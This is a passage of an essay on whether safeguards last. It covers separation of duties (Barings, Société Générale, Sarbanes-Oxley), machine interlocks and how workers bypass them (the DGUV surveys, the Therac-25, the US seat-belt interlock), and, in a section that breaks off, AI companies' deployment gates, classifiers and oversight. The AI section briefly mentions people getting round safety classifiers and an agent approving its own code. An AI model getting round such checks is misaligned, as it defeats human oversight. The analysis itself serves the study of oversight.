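Separation of duties also relies on more than one person, but each handles a different step of the transaction. Businesses divided work this way long before any statute required it. Since 2002, US law has made the managers of listed companies vouch publicly for such controls.

### One payment in four steps

Suppose a supplier bills a factory $18,000 for a pump. An engineer requests the payment. A budget manager approves it after comparing the bill with the order and the delivery note. A clerk executes it by sending the money. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the bank statement with the approved requests, checking line by line that they match.

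An engineer who could also approve requests could invent a supplier and bill the factory for pumps that never arrived. A manager who could also send money could approve a genuine bill and pay it into a private account. A clerk who also reconciled the statement could steal money and mark the line as matched. Separating requests from approval, and approval from payment, stops a fraud before the money leaves. Separating payment from reconciliation only reveals it afterwards, so its value depends on how soon the accountant checks the statement.

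Two people can cover all four steps if one requests and executes while the other approves and reconciles. Neither can then complete and hide a fraud alone. But someone who approved a false bill without reading it will probably miss it again when reconciling at the end of the month. With a larger staff, someone who hadn't approved the bill could do the reconciling.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), MIT computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this practice into rules for computers. Military systems mainly controlled who could read secrets, while businesses cared more about who could change records.

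In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only through approved programs, each of which must leave the data in a valid state. A payment, for example, must reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. The computer keeps a list of permitted (user, program, data) triples and refuses any combination that isn't on it.

Separation of duties then becomes a condition on the list. For any user *u* and payment file *p*, the list may not contain both (*u*, approve, *p*) and (*u*, send, *p*). A less strict version applies the condition to each payment separately, so two managers may approve each other's requests but never their own.

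The computer can enforce the list of who may use each program, but a person has to certify that the list gives no one a dangerous combination of duties. Clark and Wilson therefore required that anyone who can certify a program, or change who may use it, be unable to run it. The same condition would stop an AI agent from approving code it had written. Every program must also write to a log that nobody can erase. People who collude can still defeat the scheme, as they can a two-person rule.

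### Barings had no separation to defeat

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995. The Board of Banking Supervision published the official inquiry's findings that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised for Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Nick Leeson had joined the bank's Singapore futures business in 1992 as general manager and head trader, and began concealing losses almost at once. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his own trades, as if the factory had let the clerk who sends the money reconcile the bank statement.

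The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings didn't act. The loss had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed, so about three-quarters of it arose in the last eight weeks. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds that every market in which Leeson had open positions moved against him in the final two weeks of February. If someone else had taken over the back office at the end of 1994, Barings would still have lost a lot of money, but it might well have survived.

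Other checks could have made up for the missing one. London sent Singapore the money that funded the losses without independently checking the requests. Managers in London believed they were lending clients more than £300 million, against collateral of only about £31 million, yet the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. The subsidiary's outside auditor, Coopers and Lybrand Singapore, described its controls as satisfactory, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with one man holding both jobs.

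The Bank of England had weakened a separate safeguard. Banks normally had to give notice before taking on an exposure worth more than 25% of their capital. In 1993 the Bank gave Barings an "informal concession" from this rule, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The inquiry couldn't determine whether that delay contributed to the collapse. It also couldn't establish whether Leeson had acted alone, because he declined to cooperate and legal obstacles prevented it from seeing some of the Singapore documents.

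### Société Générale had separation on paper

Regulation 97-02 already required French banks to keep the units that make trades strictly independent of the units that validate and settle them. Société Générale complied on its organisation chart. Jérôme Kerviel traded, while the assistant who recorded his trades and made the first checks reported to a separate operations division. The bank still lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 on positions that Kerviel had hidden.

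*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's own inspectors, explains Kerviel's method. The limit on his desk applied to its net position, so he offset each real bet on share prices with an invented trade in the opposite direction. He gave many of the invented trades a late start date, because banks don't confirm such trades with the other party until a few days before they start. He cancelled and replaced each one before confirmation was due. The inspectors counted 947 invented trades of this type. Kerviel had worked in the department that checked trades, and the French finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008) relays the bank's view that this had taught him how the controls worked.

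The banking supervisor, the Commission bancaire, ruled that the trading assistants had lacked the necessary independence from traders in practice, despite the organisation chart (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). Traders on Kerviel's desk also had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the software. The bank had a project to remove those rights, but it wasn't due to reach his desk until later in 2008. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the software enforced a list of permissions that contradicted the organisation chart.

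One lapse fits the erosion view closely. In 2006, the bank dropped its daily check on provisions, which are entries that adjust the recorded value of trades, after automating a monthly one. Kerviel then used provisions to hide his earnings in the middle of the month, when nobody checked them. Supervision also lapsed when his manager resigned in January 2007 and the bank didn't replace him until April. In March, Kerviel validated the earnings of his own main portfolio, and by the end of that month his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion.

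The inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, but could not show a link for the other ten. Staff had nearly always followed the procedures. They asked about the anomaly and received an answer, but usually didn't verify it because no procedure told them to. When the Eurex exchange wrote to the bank in November 2007 to ask about Kerviel's trading, the compliance department based its replies on his own explanations.

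If each of the 39 directly linked alerts had carried just a one in twenty chance, independent of the others, that someone would check Kerviel's story with an outside party and expose him, he would have had about a 14% chance (0.95^39) of surviving them all. All 39 could fail because they shared the same weakness, which was that a plausible reply was enough to close the case.

Collusion may also have contributed. The assistant entered almost 15% of the invented trades, and the inspectors reported signs that he knew of the fraud. They couldn't question him during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. The supervisor's finding stands whether or not he colluded, since an assistant who merely defers to a trader provides little more protection than one who helps him.

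Barings had never separated Leeson's two jobs. Société Générale did separate duties, but mostly in form. The separation still had some value, because accounting staff who calculated the bank's capital requirements eventually exposed the fraud, whereas Leeson had no such colleagues in Singapore.

The law had not kept the functions apart at Société Générale. The Commission bancaire reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million, less than a thousandth of what it had already lost, after taking into account how quickly it had begun repairing its controls. A €4 million fine will hardly change the behaviour of a bank that is indifferent to losing billions, so such a rule has to work mainly by making someone check the controls before a loss occurs.

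### What section 404 asks for

The US Congress tried to keep duties separate by law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires managers to state each year that they are responsible for internal controls over financial reporting, and to assess whether those controls work. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

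Neither part requires a company to separate duties. Managers judge their controls against a recognised framework, usually one from COSO, an accounting body. That framework includes separation of duties as a standard control, but a company can combine two jobs if another control makes up for the overlap. The attestation also separates duties, at a higher level, because the people who run the controls are no longer the only ones who judge them.

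The requirement was expensive at first. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the legal threshold for compliance, which should otherwise be much alike. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth $75 million or more had to comply from late 2004, while smaller ones could wait. Iliev found that compliance nearly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

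These results come from the most expensive years. In 2007 regulators replaced the first auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas, and costs fell. The threshold also let companies avoid the safeguard by staying small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies near it had held down their size, for example by investing less and paying out more cash.

The benefits are harder to establish. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that financial reporting had apparently improved since the act, but that the research attributing the improvement to it was weak. The costs were substantial and burdened smaller companies most. They found it unclear whether the act had discouraged companies from going public, and research on its net benefit to society was inconclusive.

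Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that companies exempt from the audit of internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some probably had weak controls that they reported as sound, and failing to fix them reduced later earnings by an estimated $719 million. Share prices also took longer to reflect the problems, which delayed a fall of $935 million in market value. The $935 million is largely a transfer from people who bought shares before the fall to the people who sold to them, so it shouldn't be added to the $719 million. The estimates also depend on a statistical model to identify which companies probably had hidden weaknesses.

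Kinney and Shepardson (2011) found some evidence that auditors were less essential. When small companies began publishing managers' assessments without an auditor's attestation, they disclosed many more serious weaknesses than before, and their audit fees rose much less than those of companies that needed an attestation. Managers' reports seem to provide part of the benefit at a much lower price, but an auditor matters most at companies whose managers would rather not find weaknesses.

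### Three exemptions and a proposal

Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, have narrowed section 404(b) three times. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 permanently exempted companies below the $75 million line. The JOBS Act of 2012 exempted "emerging growth companies", most of them newly listed, for up to five years unless they grew large sooner. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million if their publicly traded shares were worth less than $700 million.

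In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger step in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which would change how listed companies are classified. Only "large accelerated filers" would still need an attestation, and the threshold for that class would rise from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly traded shares, as Ho explains in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. Newly listed companies of any size would be exempt for at least five years, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026).

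The SEC estimates that the share of public companies exempt from attestation would grow from 64.6% to 80.8%, Mondaq reports. The commission counted 1,721 companies that would become exempt, according to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Significant Overhaul of Filer Status Framework*. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that managers at every public company would still have to make their own assessment.

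In September 2026 the commission had not yet approved the plan, and accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that it would put at risk, according to Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*. The firms are a clear example of the invested groups that Patashnik expects to defend a reform.

The Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC to reject a related New York Stock Exchange proposal to give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). The institute has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but internal auditors at Barings did notice that Leeson held two roles. If the SEC approved both proposals, a company could spend its first five years on the exchange with neither an internal audit function nor an outside opinion on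 its controls.

Congress also came close to abolishing the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act created to inspect the auditors of listed companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after the parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it broke the rules for budget legislation.

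### Erosion, or a better fit

Each exemption looks moderate compared with the one before, as did each new greasing interval for the MD-80's jackscrew. A company with more than $100 million in revenue now generally needs an attestation once its publicly traded shares are worth $75 million. The proposal would raise that threshold to $2 billion, about 27 times as high. Share prices have risen several-fold since 2010, but that explains only part of the increase.

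The law professor Georgiev (2026) makes a version of this argument in a letter to the SEC. He supports simpler categories, but points out that Congress designed emerging growth status as a temporary on-ramp, whereas the proposal would make lighter treatment the permanent default for any company that stays below the new threshold. The 2010 exemption borrows its terms from SEC rules, so the commission can narrow the statute's reach without a vote in Congress by redefining "accelerated filer". Georgiev doubts that Congress authorised the SEC to narrow it on this scale.

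The other reading is that lawmakers have been fitting the cost to the risk. Much of the work of an attestation is the same for a small company as for a large one, so the cost takes a bigger share of a small company's income. The proposal would keep the requirement for companies that make up only 19.2% of the total but account for 93.5% of the value of publicly traded shares, according to SEC estimates in the National Law Review.

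However, the value of a company's shares shows how much investors could lose but is a poor guide to how likely a loss is. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) found that companies with serious control weaknesses tended to be smaller, younger and faster-growing than others. A small finance department also has fewer people to divide duties among. The exemptions therefore cover many of the companies most likely to have weaknesses that an outside check could find.

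The dispute depends on how many large losses attestation prevents. By a rough calculation, the $400 million in fees comes to about $230,000 for each of the 1,721 companies, and more if some are already exempt as emerging growth companies. Assuming that the $400 million is an annual cost, the fees would be worth paying if attestation prevented four losses of $100 million a year among those companies. Including staff time would raise that threshold somewhat. Nobody has shown whether the number of such losses prevented each year is nearer zero or ten, and the studies of exempt companies cover firms much smaller than these.

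The exemptions also differ in what they took away. The SEC had repeatedly postponed attestation for the smallest companies before 2010, so Dodd-Frank only made their existing relief permanent. The 2012 exemption was temporary by design, and Iliev's results gave a reason to spare small companies. These two steps fit the cost-to-risk reading fairly well. The 2020 change removed a working check from companies that were already paying for it, and the 2026 proposal would do the same to many more, including some worth well over $1 billion. The proposal's stated aim is to encourage companies to go public, but Coates and Srinivasan had found the evidence for that effect unclear. The erosion reading is more persuasive here, because the SEC would be giving up a check for a benefit that may not occur.

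Even so, the core of section 404 has lasted for more than two decades. Managers at every public company must still sign an assessment of their controls, and the largest companies must still pay an outside auditor to test it. The law has been better at preserving this public duty than at keeping its scope broad. It affects how work is divided only indirectly, through managers and auditors who may accept an organisation chart as proof that duties are separate, as Coopers and Lybrand accepted the controls in Singapore.

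## Whether an interlock outlasts a written rule

Workers bypass interlocks, manufacturers leave them out of new models, and in 1974 the US Congress forbade a regulator to require one. This happens even though there is good reason to expect interlocks to last longer than written rules. An interlock works without supervision, whether or not the operator has read the rules. A switch on a machine's guard, for example, can cut the power as soon as someone opens the guard, whereas an organisation chart can't stop a trader from entering a false trade.

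Safety engineers attribute an interlock's survival more to whether bypassing it brings an advantage than to discipline or training. IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, writes in a text that appears in Certifico's *incentive to bypass protective devices* that bypassing ends "only if machines are designed such that tampering presents no advantages".

In KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), Ralf Apfeld of the accident insurers ranks three measures for manufacturers. The most important is to give workers as little reason as possible to bypass a device. Manufacturers can also make bypassing harder, for example with switches that respond only to a coded key, and they can program the machine to detect it. A control system might flag a guard that registers as shut all day even though the machine needs a new workpiece every few minutes.

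### What the 37% figure counts

KANBrief also says a 2006 study showed that around 37% of protective devices on machinery are defeated, temporarily or permanently. This is the best-known figure on the subject. The study, by the German accident insurers who now form DGUV, reached it by averaging the opinions of 940 people, not by counting devices.

Researchers collected the questionnaires in 2004, mostly at training centres for the metalworking and electrical industries. About 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other people attending courses. The form asked what percentage of protective devices on machines were, "in your opinion", bypassed permanently and what percentage temporarily. The DGUV annex gives average answers of 14.11% for permanent bypassing and 22.72% for temporary, which add up to 36.83%.

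Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for temporary bypassing. The averages have standard errors of less than one point, so the survey measured the respondents' average opinion precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong. Company safety specialists estimated the total at about 32%, and inspectors at 38%.

The researchers had considered inspecting every plant, but the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 companies. Managers would also have had to let inspectors see the machines in their everyday state. Accident statistics couldn't replace inspections because they didn't record bypassing separately. The 37% is therefore an informed guess about German metalworking in 2004, and a poor basis for claims about machinery in general.

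### Why workers bypass guards

The study's evidence on motives is better, because inspectors also described 202 actual bypasses that they had found or staff had shown them. This sample probably contains too many obvious bypasses and too few hidden in software.

The most commonly bypassed device was the electromechanical switch that detects whether a guard is closed. On many machines, closing the guard pushes a shaped metal key into the switch. A worker can unscrew that key, or find a spare, and leave it in the switch so the machine always registers a closed guard. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had demonstrated the bypass.

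Speed and visibility explain more of the bypassing than outdated machinery does, since 58% of the machines whose age was known dated from 1995 or later. About a quarter of those asked what they gained from the bypass named faster work. Those who estimated the difference thought that clearing a fault would take an average of 59% longer without the bypass. Of the ways a device could hinder the job, respondents rated an obstructed view of the work highest.

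Workers had bypassed the protective devices on some machines for set-up or automatic running. On 30 to 40% of those machines, they had no safe way to do that work with the device active, so they had to break the rule to finish the job, like the French maintenance workers in Bourrier's study who couldn't get a procedure revised.

Making a guard harder to bypass achieves little by itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a guard adds 30 seconds each time an operator clears a jam, and the operator clears 20 jams a day. A bypass that takes 12 minutes to set up saves as much time as it took after 24 jams, early on the second day. If a coded switch raises the setup time to two hours, the operator still recovers that time in 12 working days. Bypassing a guard saves the operator time only if the guard slows the work.

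The study also suggests that operators underestimate the danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors and safety specialists rated the hazard from the bypasses at 4.23 on average, while the operators' average was 2.53. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*, call this a significant underestimation. But operators answered this part of the form themselves in only 70 of the 202 cases. In another 96 an inspector filled it in, usually without the operator's help, so the gap partly reflects what inspectors think operators believe.

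Design was not the only influence. Managers tolerated bypassing in nearly 60% of the cases and expected it in about 14%.

### From set-up to predicted bypass

IFA's *A new app* (2018) describes an assessment matrix that IFA developed from these findings. The method is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. According to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, the standard requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat an interlock.

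IFA's *MaSeM*, the web version of the tool, explains that the assessor lists the machine's operating modes, its protective devices and every task people perform in the guarded area. For each task, the assessor compares working with and without the device and rates each advantage of bypassing it, such as higher speed or a better view. *Stop manipulation*, a poster from the safety equipment maker Pilz, shows the scale as 0 for no benefit, + for a minor one and ++ for a substantial one.

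The assessor also asks whether the selected mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it without a bypass. If either answer is no, IFA considers the machine unsafe, however low the other ratings are.

A lathe may be built to run only with its guard closed. A worker setting up a new job has to bring the cutting tool very close to the spinning metal and watch where it touches, but the guard blocks the view. The ratings below are illustrative.

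| Task on the lathe | Time saved by a bypass | Better view | Possible without a bypass? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making parts automatically | 0 | 0 | Yes | No incentive |
| Adjusting the tool, no set-up mode | ++ | ++ | No | Bypass likely |
| Adjusting the tool, slow set-up mode | + | 0 | Yes | Weak incentive |

In set-up mode, the lathe turns slowly with the guard open, but only while the worker holds down a button. The worker can see the tool, which removes the main reason for the bypass.

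*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports a similar result from a trial of a related assessment tool, which lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. At one company, the tool rated the probability of a bypass during tool adjustment on a lathe as "significant", the second-highest of four levels. The reasons included poor visibility, convenience and the lack of an operating mode for the task. On a lathe at another company, the operator had no reason to bypass a guard that protected colleagues from flying metal, and the probability was rated as low.

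The matrix also shows how one badly designed task can lead workers to bypass a guard for every other task. The lathe operator has no reason to bypass the guard during automatic production. But in 69% of the German cases, workers who had bypassed a device for a particular task left it bypassed during automatic running. An assessor who looked only at automatic production would predict that workers would not bypass the guard.

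The method still depends on the judgement of whoever assigns the ratings. In the trial, safety practitioners assessed whether the predicted levels matched conditions at their companies. Counting bypasses several months later would be a stricter test.

### What the later survey adds

Respondents to a second survey estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, and those in wood and metalworking put the figure at 39.6%. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that the survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and received 839 responses. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) rounds this to 840 safety specialists and dates the start to the end of 2019.

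The metalworking figure is slightly above the earlier 37%, but the new survey asked about machines, while the old one asked about individual devices. If every machine had three guards and each had an independent 15% chance of being bypassed, about 39% of machines would have at least one bypassed guard, so the later estimate is compatible with a large improvement. Among respondents, 57.3% thought bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% thought it had increased. DGUV recruited them at trade fairs and seminars and through journals and social media advertisements, so they may not be typical.

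The answers mostly support the design view. Respondents said workers most often bypass safeguards for fault clearance, set-up and repair, all of which require getting close to the machine or seeing inside it. About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, while 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls, which hinder work less. A light barrier may also be harder to bypass than a switch, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

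Management also seems to matter. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere. They also reported accidents from bypassing more often, at 36.8% against 17.9%. But managers at a company with many bypasses have more chances to notice one and let it pass, so frequent bypassing may partly explain the tolerance.

When DGUV asked specialists what would help most, 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management and 41.5% chose safeguards that are easier to use. This conflicts with the engineers' ranking of measures. The specialists' opinions don't show which measure works better, but they suggest that many practitioners think good design isn't enough.

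### The interlocks that the Therac-25 left out

A worker who bypasses a guard knows it is there, but patients and operators had no reason to know about the protection that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) removed in its Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

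The machine could aim a beam of electrons directly at shallow tissue or convert it into X-rays to reach deeper tumours. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a metal filter in its path absorbed much of the output. A turntable put the right equipment in front of the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

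An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware. Leveson and Turner observe that this was becoming more common, as companies decided that hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense or put more trust in software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

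In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but the program stopped checking for edits partway through. An experienced operator could type fast enough to make a correction after the checks stopped and before the magnets were set. When that happened, the turntable moved into position for electrons while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings.

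The machine stopped and displayed an underdose reading and "Malfunction 54", an error that the clinic's instructions didn't properly explain. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. In April the same sequence of keystrokes caused an overdose in another patient at the clinic, who died within three weeks.

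Six known overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. The last, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different software fault, and the causes of the earliest ones are less certain.

The Therac-20 also had the fault found at Tyler. Fuses and breakers on the University of Chicago's Therac-20 sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class of students began using it. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings had triggered the same error. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

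Rasmussen had warned that layers of protection hide failures in one another, and here the hardware had hidden a potentially lethal error in the software. The blown fuses were also evidence that the interlock was working. Designers who plan to remove an interlock could learn a lot by counting how often it trips on the existing model and tracing the cause of each trip.

### What AECL put back

People outside the company had asked for more hardware before the deaths in Tyler. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator and the clinic's lawyer later requested one too. AECL improved the switches and the software instead, and said this had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Hospital staff in Yakima relied on that claim when they ruled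 out an overdose in a patient they had treated that December.

The regulator also wanted certain malfunctions to end the treatment, so that an operator couldn't continue with one keystroke. AECL only cut the permitted retries from five to three. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 minor dose-rate faults on some days, so pressing "P" to continue had become routine, as approving prompts can for users of AI tools.

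In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and told AECL to recommend that clinics stop using it for routine treatment until it was repaired. Among other changes, the agency asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's modifications included an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong.

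An FDA official later wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every software error, but that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results. A hardware interlock is valuable because it can stop an overdose even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

The Therac-25's manufacturer left out interlocks from earlier models, which saved the cost of duplicating them. Operators didn't remove them and had nothing to gain from bypassing them, so the design view doesn't explain their loss. An interlock that no user wants to bypass can still disappear when engineers design the next model.

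Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Some thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A single software error could then create the danger and also disable the protection against it, which would be a common-cause failure.

### The car that wouldn't start

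The US seat-belt interlock worked, but the public hated it. In the early 1970s, few American drivers wore seat belts and no law required them to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags, but these weren't ready. As a stopgap, it required an interlock in 1974 models without automatic protection, from 15 August 1973. The engine would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

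The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study requested by Congress, explains how designers tried to keep drivers from bypassing the interlock. Drivers had defeated an earlier buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them. The interlock checked the order of events, so the driver had to sit down before fastening the belt.

L. S. Robertson observed drivers in several metropolitan areas and reported in 1975 that 59% of those in 1974 cars with interlocks wore a belt, compared with 28% of those in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%. According to a later estimate, belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45%. If belted and unbelted drivers crashed equally often, an increase in belt use from 28% to 59% would have cut drivers' deaths in these cars by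 about 16%.

Many owners soon disconnected the interlock or found a way around it. By 1977, belt use was 29.2% in 1974 cars and 21.1% in 1976 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977). Interlock cars' lead in belt use, once 31 to 39 percentage points, had shrunk to about eight. The decline is approximate because the surveys covered different cities and compared different models.

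Drivers had good reasons to be annoyed. Many found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors that detected a person in the seat were unreliable. The interlock also applied when someone only wanted to let the engine idle or move the car a short distance. Only 28% of drivers in the previous year's cars wore belts, so the interlock would have interfered with about 72% of drivers. At the 2002 rate of belt use, 75%, it would have interfered with 25%.

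NHTSA also had little evidence to defend the rule. It had introduced the interlock without extensive trials, and the one study it had funded used rental cars. Drivers in that study wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with only a buzzer, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But people are less likely to tamper with a rental car than with their own, so the study probably overstated the buzzer's effect. Robertson's much clearer results appeared after Congress had acted.

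On 27 October 1974, just over 14 months after the requirement took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. The agency then required only a light and a chime of four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without a reminder.

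The ban was still in force in 2004, according to the Transportation Research Board. NHTSA could require only the short reminder, although manufacturers were free to install interlocks. Most avoided such aggressive systems, but Ford had introduced a chime and flashing light that came on repeatedly for up to five minutes. Preliminary research found that belt use was 7% higher among drivers who had it.

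The eight-second chime lasted for at least three decades, although it had almost no effect. Drivers had no reason to disconnect it because they could ignore it. The design view doesn't distinguish between devices people leave alone because their designers made them convenient and devices people leave alone because they don't affect what anyone does. Assessing whether a safeguard will last therefore requires measuring separately whether it works.

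### Why blame didn't save the seat-belt interlock

Fear of blame probably helped preserve the shoe rule at American airports, but it gave the interlock much less protection. Car crashes kill one or two people at a time, and people tend to blame the drivers. Members of Congress could therefore remove the interlock with little risk that voters would blame them for any particular death.

Written laws later raised belt use, as the interlock had briefly done. States began to require seat belts in the mid-1980s, and belt use grew from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002, largely because of these laws and publicised enforcement. In states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, 80% of people wore one, compared with 69% in the other states. Under a law, a driver can still move a car across a driveway without a belt because police are unlikely to care, whereas the interlock applied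 even then.

### The removals that hardware resists and invites

Hardware interlocks are hard to hollow out. A nurse can sign for a second check without doing it, but an interlocked lathe won't start while its guard is open. Interlocks also don't depend on people's memory. They leave less room for the kind of small relaxations that lengthened the greasing interval of the MD-80's jackscrew, because a switch that cuts the power when a guard opens can't be relaxed by 10% after a good year.

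An interlock is less effective against a determined user who has a screwdriver and 12 minutes. An inspector can see a bypass, such as a spare key in a switch, but workers can usually undo it quickly, so an announced inspection may find nothing.

An interlock's rigidity prevents small relaxations, but it also makes permanent bypasses more likely. A supervisor can waive a written rule for an hour while someone clears a fault. If an interlock has no safe mode for that job, the worker has to disable it, and then often leaves it disabled. Designers can prevent this by building in the exceptions that the work requires, with limits such as making the machine run slowly and only while the worker holds down a button.

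Rigidity also makes an interlock more likely to be repealed when it affects a large part of the public. An unpopular written rule can survive because lax enforcement gives its opponents less to complain about. If a car won't start until the driver buckles up, every driver who doesn't want to has the same complaint.

An interlock is most likely to be lost when a manufacturer replaces the machine, because it protects only the machine that contains it. The manufacturer can leave the interlock out of the next model without disabling an existing one or announcing the change. A written requirement can prevent this, as the FDA's demand for a turntable interlock did after the Therac-25 accidents. An interlock can outlast a written rule in everyday use, but it usually survives a redesign only if a written rule requires it.

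## Whether AI deployment gates hold under competition

A deployment gate is a rule usually written by the AI company that has to obey it. The company can lose customers to a rival if it holds back a model, and it can generally rewrite the gate without outside approval. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published gates since 2023, and by early 2026 all three had terms that let them consider their rivals' actions. Yet later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they could have sold.

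A company may keep a model off the market because a gate required it or because it chose to wait after seeing the results, so a withheld model doesn't prove that a gate worked. A gate binds in advance if the company sets the condition before it knows how a model will perform, and can't release a model that fails without openly breaking or changing its own rule. A choice to wait protects the public just as well while it lasts, but the company can reverse it a week later without breaking any promise.

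### From capability test to release decision

Anthropic's gate for biological weapons follows the usual steps. Researchers test the model, starting with quick tests of its biology knowledge, and compare the results with a capability threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds in this area. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

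A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any classifiers.

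To decide whether the safeguards are good enough, Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft a report, which other employees check for flaws. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rivals' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

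Clark and Wilson, who set out separation of duties for computers, wanted nobody to be able both to change a rule and to act under it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether a model satisfies it. Much therefore depends on the board, which must approve the changes. Outside experts must review the report when it covers very capable models and the public version leaves out important information. These experts can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

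Competition can weaken any step of a deployment gate while the others stay intact. Hurried testers may miss a capability, managers may decide that an ambiguous result falls short of the threshold, and the company may require a weaker safeguard than it had planned.

### A promise to pause

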